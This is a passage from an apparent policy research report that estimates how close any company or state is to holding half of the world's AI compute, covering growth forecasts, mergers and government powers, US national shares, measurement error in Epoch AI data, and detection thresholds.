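Dean's forecast ends in 2027. If the leader's share kept growing 1.5-fold a year from 20%, it would reach half in about 2.3 more years, early in 2030. But most of the leader's gain up to 2027 comes from users outside frontier AI. In his forecast, smaller users in the US drop from 23% of the world's compute to 11%, and those elsewhere from 18% to 11%. Google and Meta also move most of their compute to frontier work. By the end of 2027, the leader, its four main American rivals and China's frontier developers together have about 77% of the world's AI compute. That leaves about 23% outside frontier AI, but the leader would need another 30 percentage points to reach half. At least some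 of those points would have to come from other frontier developers, who would be much less willing to give up compute than a company running old recommendation models.

### If the world's growth slows

*Europe 2031* assumes that growth in the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, slows from 3.4-fold a year historically to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The total still rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The slowdown is mainly due to a shortage of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. *Europe 2031* expects there to be about 700 by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031.

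In the first formula, a lower G shortens the leader's wait, so a slowdown appears to help the leader. That holds only if the leader keeps growing at its old rate, which soon becomes impossible. If the world's stock grew 1.25-fold a year, an actor could quadruple its compute in a year only if it started with no more than 8.3% of the total, and OpenAI already has more than that.

If an actor instead keeps growing a third faster than the world, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, it grows about 1.67-fold a year when the world grows 1.25-fold. The first formula still gives 5.3 years, because it depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. But the actor would need 29% of new chips in the first year, 92% in the fifth and 122% in the sixth, so its share would stall at about 46%. A slowdown in world growth can therefore keep a fast-growing leader just short of half.

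Growth in H100e would probably exceed 1.25-fold, because chips become more efficient. In Dean's figures, the power needed per H100e drops by about a fifth each year. If that continued, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.55-fold growth in H100e. The actor could then barely reach half in its sixth year, when it would be buying at a rate equal to nearly 90% of that year's new chips.

### Mergers, seizures and leases

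Both formulas work only if shares change smoothly, but a merger, a government order or a large contract can move millions of chips from one actor to another in a day. Anyone relying on a growth trend would miss such a transfer, and published estimates might take months to include it.

When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gained the use of about 276,000 H100e, equal to 1.7% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 and 23% of what Anthropic had been using. If Anthropic had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's compute tripled, it would have taken almost nine months to raise its share by as much. Anthropic didn't have to wait for new chips, because SpaceX had already installed the ones it rented. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres now shows SpaceXAI as Colossus 1's owner and Anthropic as its user, even in entries for 2024, when xAI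 was using it. Anyone who took those entries literally would count the chips as Anthropic's almost two years too early.

If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, they would have about 18% of running compute and, at the growth rates above, would reach half in 3.5 years, compared with 5.3 for OpenAI alone. Among chip owners, a combined Google and Microsoft would have 42% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and adding Amazon would bring the total to 55%. Competition authorities would almost certainly try to stop that merger. Many mergers also add little compute to a developer's share. For example, SpaceX's purchase of xAI changed who controlled the Colossus sites but gave xAI no other AI developer's chips.

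Governments can cause the largest jumps. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's share of world AI compute goes from 20% to 50% when the president consolidates American projects. At Dean's growth rate of 1.5-fold a year, the same increase would have taken more than two years.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relays reports that senior US officials have discussed buying government stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea of giving the government shares voluntarily. A small stake wouldn't change anyone's compute share, because it wouldn't let the government direct the company's chips, but a controlling stake would transfer the company's whole share to the government at once.

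The newsletter ExoBrain (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic risked being compelled under the Defense Production Act, the law the president uses in *AI 2027*, for refusing to remove safeguards against mass surveillance of civilians and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute concerned what Anthropic's models may do, so it is only weak evidence that the government would hand one company's chips to another.

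Shares can fall just as suddenly, when a lease ends or when companies that one president forced together separate under the next.

### Half of a growing total

Half of the compute running at the end of 2025 was 8 million H100e. If the world's stock triples every year, that amount will be a sixth of the total after one year and less than 6% after two, although the chips can still do as much as before.

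This matters if some dangerous uses of AI need a certain quantity of compute, regardless of how much everyone else has. In a more speculative part of his forecast, Dean estimates that in late 2027 the leading company could run 600,000 copies of superhuman AI researchers on about a million H100e. That is 1% of the world total he expected by then, but it would have been about 12% of the total he gives for the end of 2024. If a million H100e were enough to do something catastrophic, dozens of actors might be able to do it by 2027, and none of them would need close to half of the world's compute.

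OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 44% of Dean's estimate of the world total two years earlier. It is also more than the total in Epoch AI's chip sales data for 2022 and 2023, about 1.6 million H100e, although those data leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei for that period.

If the concern is that one actor could overpower all the others, a share of world compute is a better threshold than a fixed quantity, because rivals' compute grows too. Half of all the chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to 10 million H100e. At its 2025 growth rate, Google would have owned that much compute by the middle of 2026, but its share of the world's chips would have risen only from 25% to about 28%.

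## Does the United States already hold a majority?

More than half of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and US companies own more than half of the world total. Both shares are a little over 70% by current estimates. If the majority threshold applies to countries, the United States passed it years ago. But it is much less clear that the United States counts as one actor, because no American official can reassign the country's chips the way Google's management can reassign Google's.

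### Where the chips are

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) catalogued about 500 large AI computing sites in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using company announcements, rankings and other public sources. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in their data, and China had 15%. They estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but the shares would still be right if they found about the same proportion in every country. The true US share would be below half only if they had found more than three times as large a proportion of American capacity as of capacity elsewhere.

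Pilz and colleagues consider the country shares fairly reliable because they could check those shares against other data. The data are most likely to be incomplete for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI has since tried tracking chips instead of buildings, using customs records and estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Even if the records had wrongly placed all 1.6 million in the United States, the US share would still be above 60%.

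The American share of new compute is also rising. According to Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, it was 60–63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. If the US kept adding 78% of new compute while the world's stock tripled each year, its share of the stock would rise from 72% to 76% in a year and then level off at 78%.

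These yearly figures imply that the US had only a little over 60% of the stock at the end of 2024, so the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found a few months later may have been too high. Large American clusters get a lot of publicity, which probably makes them easier to find.

A count by electric power gives a similar answer. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* that the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data centres in 2024, or 67%. If published building plans are carried out, the US would have 35.3 of 48.5 gigawatts in 2030, or 73%. China would have 2.5 gigawatts, but many Chinese plans may not be public. The US share in 2030 would be as low as half only if capacity in the rest of the world were 2.7 times what Xie and colleagues could document.

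*Europe 2031* projects a slightly lower US share, a little under 70% in 2031. This is what remains after it assigns about 15% to China, about 5% to Europe and about 11% to the rest of the world. The projection is in gigawatts, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips are less efficient. It also includes announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which total almost 24 gigawatts. The US would keep its majority even if companies built all of them.

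### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share for all US owners must be higher. SpaceX's two Memphis sites, which had roughly 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, add almost three percentage points, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave add more.

The US shares by location and by ownership are close, but they count different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't break its totals down by country, and notes that the US hyperscalers often build abroad. Foreign companies also build in the US. A list of clusters that Epoch AI published in 2025 includes a planned 300-megawatt site in New Jersey for Nebius, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam. That site would add to the US share by location but not by ownership. The list also includes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi,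 which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate in partnership with US companies. Depending on who bought the chips, that campus might add only to the US share by ownership.

### What US law reaches

The US government has some power over chips that are neither in the United States nor owned by Americans. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD designed about 96% of the AI compute sold by September 2025, and US export rules can set conditions on where their chips go.

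The Commerce Department extended this power on 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to compute equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Existing providers have ninety days to get licences or face restrictions on future exports. A data centre that refuses to answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute remotely, so the rule could matter a great deal if the department enforces it, though ChinaTalk doubts that it will.

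The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also lets companies with US headquarters ship chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries without the extra licence that other buyers need, as long as the exporter reports the shipments each month.

Export controls mostly give the United States the power to withhold chips. A Malaysian data centre that ignores the rule may get no more American chips, but the ones it has will keep running, and Washington can't make the data centre run an American model on them.

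| What the share counts | US share | What the government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the US | 72% of compute supplied since 2022 | Give orders under domestic law, and enforce them on site |
| Compute owned by five US companies | 71% at the end of 2025 | Give orders to the owners, though a host country might block them abroad |
| Compute designed by US companies | About 96% of compute sold by September 2025 | Refuse new exports or attach conditions to them |

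### Is the country one actor?

The US government owns very little AI compute. In Pilz and colleagues' worldwide data, companies' share of capacity rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The Energy Department's Frontier supercomputer, which led their list as recently as June 2023, is equivalent to 14,566 H100s. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000.

A government doesn't control chips just because they are in its territory. Under the plans that Xie and colleagues collected, Texas would have 12.1 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, a quarter of the world's total and almost five times the capacity they document for China. Few people would call Texas a threat to the balance of power, because its governor can't tell the companies there what to compute.

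The president has more power than a governor, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of their other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that obeys isn't liable for damages to customers whose orders it can't fill as a result. So the president could plausibly order Amazon to run the armed forces' work first, and Amazon's cloud customers would have trouble suing it for the lost capacity. No court seems to have decided whether such an order could cover most of a company's chips for months.

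The Defense Production Act is less suited to what happens in *AI 2027*, where the president uses it to have several companies sell most of their compute to one competitor. The act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so the government would need willing sellers, a very broad reading of the remaining powers, or a new law.

Emergency powers have limits too. Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to stop American cloud companies from serving a foreign government, but it doesn't give him general power over what they compute for Americans. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that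 he had no authority to do so. The ruling came almost two months after the seizure, and a similar delay might be too long in a short contest over AI.

The government has also recently sought agreements with AI companies. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but its commitments do not give the government the use of any company's chips.

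Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is better evidence of how far the government is from directing the industry. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes how the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate others. The armed forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time. If the government could have directed Anthropic's work by a single decision, it would not have needed to punish the company.

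But this was an argument over contract terms, and a government fighting for survival might use stronger powers. It could also bypass a reluctant developer. Anthropic rents most of its chips from companies that might be more cooperative, so the government could get the chips from them, though that wouldn't necessarily give it access to Claude.

Segal thinks there is little question that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies, even though their interests sometimes differ from the state's. If so, China's share of the world's compute may be easier to direct than the larger American share. If Beijing could direct all the compute in China, about 10% of the world's total, Washington would need to direct about a seventh of the compute in the United States to match it, and about 70% to direct half of the world's compute.

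Three companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, owned about 55% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their chips are abroad, so the share the US government could easily control is smaller, but it would probably have a majority if it could fully direct four or five companies.

### If the US has had a majority for years

The American majority probably isn't new. Pilz and colleagues put the US share at about 70% at the start of 2019. China's share in their data grew from about 20% then to about 40% by early 2022 and has since fallen, although they aren't sure whether the growth was real or came from a gap in the data. Over the same years, the United States hasn't gained the ability to overpower all other countries combined, although the majority threshold suggests it would have.

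Perhaps the threshold is wrong. The best evidence is how little the American lead in compute has achieved. By Epoch AI's count, the US has about seven times as much compute as China. Yet Anthropic's essay *2028* (2026), which argues for widening that lead, puts the best American models at least several months ahead of China's. If a country with seven times the compute of its closest rival leads by months, it's hard to see how 51% of the world's compute would give anyone dominance.

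Anthropic says Chinese developers make up the difference by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and training their models on the answers of American ones. Renting can't account for much of the difference. If a fifth of China's compute is rented abroad and Epoch AI's 10% figure covers the rest, renting raises China's share to only about 12.5%. Training on American models' answers may matter more, but if rivals can undercut a compute majority this way, it is a weak basis for dominance unless the leader can stop them.

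The absence of a takeover doesn't prove that a majority is harmless, though. A country could have the means to overpower others and choose not to use them, and to an outsider that would look much the same as not having them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to conquer the world, but it would be odd to conclude from this that a nuclear monopoly isn't dangerous.

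Alternatively, the threshold may apply only to unified actors. This fits the argument for half, which is about one holder facing a coalition of everyone else. American AI companies compete for chips, customers and staff, and the largest owner among them had 25% of the world's compute, not 71%. The Pentagon dispute supports this reading because it shows a government and a leading developer at odds.

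The difficulty with this view is that a new law or a war could put most American compute under one authority within weeks, without anyone buying a chip. The world's largest share held by a single authority would then jump from a quarter to more than half. Someone who takes this view should therefore pay more attention to legal authority over American compute than to the national share, which has been above half for years. They also need to decide how much unity is enough, since a government that can give its own work priority on every chip has more control than one that can only block exports.

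It may also be too early to tell whether a majority of AI compute is dangerous. Today's AI can't replace most soldiers, spies or weapons scientists, so a majority of compute doesn't give a country a majority of those abilities. If AI becomes able to do their work, the same share of chips could matter far more, and the position the US already holds could become dangerous. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and the American share of new compute has been growing.

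It is plausible that the danger hasn't had time to appear, but someone could say the same about almost any threshold, including 30%. Anthropic's essay comes close to providing a test. It says that if the US and its allies block smuggling, overseas access and copying, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If they do block them and the lead is still only a few months in 2028, the case for delayed danger will be much weaker. Growth to a two-year lead would strengthen the case, though it wouldn't prove dominance.

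The unified-actor reading has the best support so far. It explains why a 70% share has coexisted with ordinary politics, and it doesn't depend on forecasts about AI. It also makes the threshold less useful as a warning, because a count of chips wouldn't show the most important event, a government taking control of the companies, until it had happened.

### Who wants an American majority?

Some people think the American share should be protected. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also expects the leading country to gain military advantages, and thinks a close race would push developers on both sides to release models without enough safety work. It believes a large lead would give democracies time to set rules and make China more willing to cooperate on safety.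 It cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Widening the lead like this would be a warning sign under the majority threshold, since the US already has more than half of the world's AI compute. Anthropic cares more about who has the majority than about its size. As an American company that competes with Chinese developers, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question.

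The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that because chipmakers can't meet demand, the US has both more leverage and more reason to make sure that every chip goes to its most valuable use (CNAS, 2026). But it also wants Congress to spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, so that rising prices don't shut out scientists. So one can favour a large American share of compute and still want it spread more widely within the country.

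Anthropic's argument that AI could let a government repress people without human enforcers applies to elected governments too. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about surveillance. Whether a majority of compute is safer with a democracy than with an authoritarian state therefore depends on courts, elections and companies that can refuse government demands. A government that unified the country's compute to beat China might weaken some of those checks.

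Other countries face danger even without a takeover. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. He adds that countries in the middle may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Pilz and colleagues expected the US to keep its lead for at least six years, partly because it could block chip supplies to any foreign project that threatened its dominance.

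Building data centres at home only partly protects a country from this. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a country can have less control than the location of its data suggests, because control also depends on who owns and supplies the chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes Japan's approach as a selective fallback, with some domestic models and compute, but notes that it still depends on global supply chains. A country in this position could run essential services for a while after a cut-off, but it would struggle to keep up with frontier AI.

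*Europe 2031* proposes that Europe have enough compute to make others hesitate before cutting it off. In its more hopeful ending, Europe aims for 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031 instead of 5%. Most of the gain would come at the expense of the US, whose share would be about nine percentage points lower but still about 60%. Europe would be safer because it had more compute of its own, even though the US kept its majority.

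## Could a majority be reached without anyone noticing?

An actor could probably control more than half of the world's AI compute for several months before the public knew. Hiding that it was getting close would be much harder. Nvidia and the large cloud companies know who buys and rents most of the chips, but everyone else relies on estimates, which can be wrong by several percentage points and tend to come out months late.

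### From sales to shares

Most estimates of compute shares begin with Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's total. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue, splits it between chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each part by that model's estimated price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. At a price of $33,000 to $42,000 each, that comes to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

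Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave sales figures that can be used to check this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Since a Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100e, the model's total was roughly 900,000 H100e below his, a gap of about 5% of all the AI compute sold by then.

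The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them spends. Epoch AI combines these figures and adjusts them where they look wrong. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before, which seems unlikely while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI infrastructure. Epoch AI therefore uses about 13% for 2025.

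Sales figures don't show how many chips a developer rents, so Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI's chips are the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling at the time, and divides the power by what each chip model draws. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips.

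Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's accounts. AI data centres get so hot that most need cooling equipment outside the building, and Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of the fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each. Epoch AI's model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates are usually less accurate than that. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a site that it estimates at 100 megawatts could easily have 75 or 135.

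Coverage has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites with about 44%. The latest figure is 45%, with a range of 30% to 78%, so nobody knows precisely how much is missing. The images also don't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e, but lists its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

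### Why some ranges are so wide

Epoch AI (2026) runs each calculation many times, drawing every uncertain input at random from a plausible range. It then reports the interval containing the middle 90% of the results. The table gives these intervals for December 2025 and converts them to shares of the 16 million H100e that were probably running.

| Developer | 90% interval (million H100e) | Share of 16 million | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
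|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 | 8–14% | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 | 6–16% | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.84–1.72 | 5–11% | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61–1.64 | 4–10% | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55–0.70 | 3–4% | 1.3 |

DeepMind's interval is wide mainly because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. Epoch AI's estimate of how many Google owned is fairly narrow, at 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e, but DeepMind's share of the running fleet could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Google's accounts are only a rough guide to that share. They list $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 under a line that mostly covers shared AI research but also includes salaries, philanthropy and some legal costs. Meta's interval is also wide because Meta doesn't say how many chips it uses to choose posts and advertisements.

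The cloud company CoreWeave is at the other extreme. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in March 2025, the documents it had to file with the US securities regulator gave its number of chips and its power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's running fleet at the end of 2025 was between 758,000 and 805,000 H100e, a difference of only 6%.

Estimates of a company's share of compute can be more reliable than estimates of its chip count. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than outsiders think, Microsoft's count and the world total both go up, so Microsoft's share barely changes. For a similar reason, Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more chips. Errors don't cancel this way for OpenAI, because its count is based on power instead of sales.

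### Four points from one correction

Epoch AI first reported that the five hyperscalers together controlled about two thirds of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. It later put these shares at 71% and 63%.

On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected its estimate of world AI compute because it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The mistake had added about a million H100e to the world total. If the hyperscalers had 14.2 million, the correction raised their estimated share from 68% of 21 million to 71% of 20 million without their buying any more chips.

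The correction hardly matters for a group that far above half, but an actor with 51% of the true total would have appeared to have 48.6% until somebody found the mistake.

The count of Amazon's chips changed even more. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed how many it had deployed. The cut removed roughly 700,000 H100e. Without it, Amazon's share of the world total would be around 15% instead of 12–13%.

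### What escapes the count

Smuggled chips are the best-studied gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many reached China. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100e, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though it might be as little as 10% or as much as 80%. This method gives about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, and gives about 700,000.

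Epoch AI combines the two to estimate that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was lower, at 452,000, partly because it assumed that fewer of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. Epoch's central estimate is about 3% of the world's compute. Counting it would raise Chinese companies' share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%, or to about 13% at the top of the interval. The world total wouldn't change, because Nvidia had already recorded these chips as sold to someone else.

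The world total also includes chips with no named owner. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or about 3.3 million H100e. Smaller cloud companies may own most of it, and some belongs to projects promoted by governments outside the United States. If a ministry bought Nvidia chips for a secret site, those chips would probably be in this group too, since Nvidia would still report the revenue.

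This puts a rough limit on secret ownership. Someone who had secretly bought all of those 3.3 million H100e would have had about a sixth of the world's compute. To reach half, they would also have needed to own about a third openly, which was more than any company had. Chips that a state makes for itself could be an exception, because their maker might not report any sales. But Huawei accounted for about 3% of the compute sold by September 2025, so even if it had made twice as many chips as analysts think, the extra chips would have added only about 3% to the world total.

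Rentals are easier to hide. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement between a developer and a cloud company at a particular site is often secret. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again, so a developer can be two contracts away from the owner. Outsiders sometimes have to work from small clues. Nvidia said in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by using its customers' clouds. Epoch AI concluded that this was OpenAI, partly because OpenAI describes itself in those words.

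An actor could in principle rent half of the world's compute by taking 70% of each hyperscaler's fleet. Each hyperscaler would know about its own contract, but only the tenant would know the total. But the hyperscalers' other customers would notice, because most of them would have nowhere to run their work.

### Near the line

Suppose a company's measured share of world AI compute is 45%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 4 percentage points. The error would be about that large if the company's chips were as hard to count as Google's. The 50% mark is 5 points away, or 1.25 standard errors. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about an 11% chance that the company already has a majority.

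OpenAI's interval is wider in proportion. The same uncertainty around a share of 45% would mean a standard error of about 7 points.

| Measured share | Chance of a majority, standard error of 4 points | Standard error of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 42% | 2% | 13% |
| 45% | 11% | 24% |
| 48% | 31% | 39% |

These figures are based on the assumption that all true shares are equally likely before anyone measures. Very large shares are rare, so the real chances are probably somewhat lower.

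Delay adds a separate error, which always makes a growing share look smaller than it is. A share that grows by a third each year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, grows by about 15% in six months. If a published share of 44% is six months old, the current share is about 51% (0.44 × 1.155), and the company passed half a few weeks ago.

Estimates can lag by more than the assumed six months. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 on 9 September 2026, more than eight months later. If a company's share had been growing at the same rate and had reached exactly half of the world's AI compute that day, the estimates would have shown it at 41%.

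### Where the warning has to go

A warning system can fail by missing a real majority or by raising an alarm about a company that isn't close to one. If the alarm goes off only at a measured share of 50%, it will miss a company with a true share of exactly half about as often as it catches one. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

The table shows how far the line must be lowered to have a 95% chance of detecting an actor that holds half of the world's AI compute. The calculations use the same standard error of 4 percentage points and assume that the actor's share grows by a third each year.

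| What the warning allows for | Measured share that triggers it |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | 43% |
| Also data that are six months old | 37% |
| Also a year in which to respond | 26% |

An alarm set at 26% of world AI compute would nearly have gone off for Google at the end of 2025. It would quite possibly have been a false alarm, since Google's share may level off at about 27%. Even with the threshold at 43% and no delay, an actor with a true share of 40% would set off the alarm about one time in five.

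Measuring every quarter wouldn't help much. If an analyst has the wrong price for a chip, the next estimate will contain the same mistake, so four readings of 45% aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. A low threshold does little harm if an alarm only leads to an audit of the company's chips, but a false alarm that leads to a forced sale could do a great deal of harm.

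### Better ways to count

If a reporting duty made the compute figures for every large holder and for the world as precise as those in CoreWeave's filing, the allowance for measurement error would shrink from nearly 7 points to about 1.5, and the first line in the table could move up from 43% to over 48%. Faster reports would help just as much with the other large source of error. Existing rules already produce some useful data by accident. For example, backup generators usually need air-quality permits, which Epoch AI uses to find out how much power a site will have. But local governments differ in what they publish.

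The United States briefly came closer to requiring companies to report their computing power. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100 equivalents at 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised a rule for regular reports.

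A chip registry would record each chip's serial number and current owner, which would help account for the quarter of Nvidia's compute that has no full breakdown. It would need regular checks, because smugglers have no reason to update it. Such checks can reveal missing chips. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China.

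Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its replies would show the farthest it could be from each server. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for chips under export control. It is unconfirmed whether Congress has passed the bill or whether any country has adopted a reporting duty like Biden's.

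Neither a registry nor a location check would reveal a majority built from leases. Pilz and colleagues point out that a system's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, because customers can often reach it remotely through the cloud. To find a customer who had leased a majority, a regulator would need cloud companies to report their largest customers, and would have to add up the contracts itself. The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access focuses on Chinese customers and doesn't address how much compute any one customer controls in total.

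### Who could hide it better?

It would be very hard for a company to hide that it owned half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. A company with half of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have needed the equivalent of twenty such campuses, which would have cost about $440 billion at the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses. The company could have split the chips between sites of less than 100 megawatts, which trackers often miss, but it would have needed more than a hundred of these sites, and its suppliers would still have reported the sales.

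But people outside the company wouldn't all find out at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to follow data centres, but sells its model to businesses instead of publishing it. Investors might therefore learn that a company was close to controlling half of the world's AI compute before most legislators did.

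A state has more ways than a company to hide its compute. It could classify its sites, exempt them from permits, and forbid its chipmakers to publish sales. But it couldn't easily hide the cooling equipment from other countries' satellites, and rival governments would have spies and a strong reason to look. So a state might hide a majority from the public for longer than a company could, but perhaps not from the governments most worried about it.

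A state that already had most of the world's chips on its territory could secretly order the companies that own them to put its work first. Satellite images and sales records would show nothing new. But hundreds of engineers would probably have to know about the order, and some of the companies' customers would notice their work slowing down.

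## Is any cutoff arbitrary, and does that matter?

Even with a perfect count of the world's chips, someone would have to decide what share should raise an alarm. One objection to choosing half is that nothing special happens between 49% and 51%. That is mostly true, but it does little to weaken the case for having a threshold. A more serious objection is that share is the wrong thing to measure, wherever you draw the line.

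### Nothing happens at 50%

"Dangerous share" is a vague term. A 2% share of compute clearly isn't dangerous and a 95% share clearly is, but reasonable people can disagree about much of the range between. One more chip never turns a harmless holder into a dangerous one, which seems to imply that a company could acquire every chip, one at a time, without ever becoming dangerous. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain isn't one. The usual response is that heaps exist even though the word "heap" is vague, and the same reasoning applies to dangerous shares.

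The contest formula has no jump at half either, except in the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the contest. So half is a cutoff people choose, like a speed limit or a voting age.

Governments routinely use such cutoffs. US law requires companies to report certain mergers before completing them, and the cutoffs change each year with national output. Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds In 2026 Annual Update* (2026) reports that the lowest cutoff for a deal's value rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million in February 2026. A $134 million deal is hardly more likely to threaten competition than a $133 million deal, but the cutoff lets companies know in advance which deals they may have to report. A compute threshold stated in H100e would also need regular updates, and would have had to triple in 2025 to keep up with the world's stock. Stating the threshold as a share of that stock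 avoids the need for these updates.

### What a bright line gains and loses

Lawyers call a precise cutoff like this a bright line. The alternative is a standard, such as "too much power", which someone has to interpret in every case. A company can tell when it is approaching a bright line and plan for it, and two people with the same data will agree about whether the company has crossed it.

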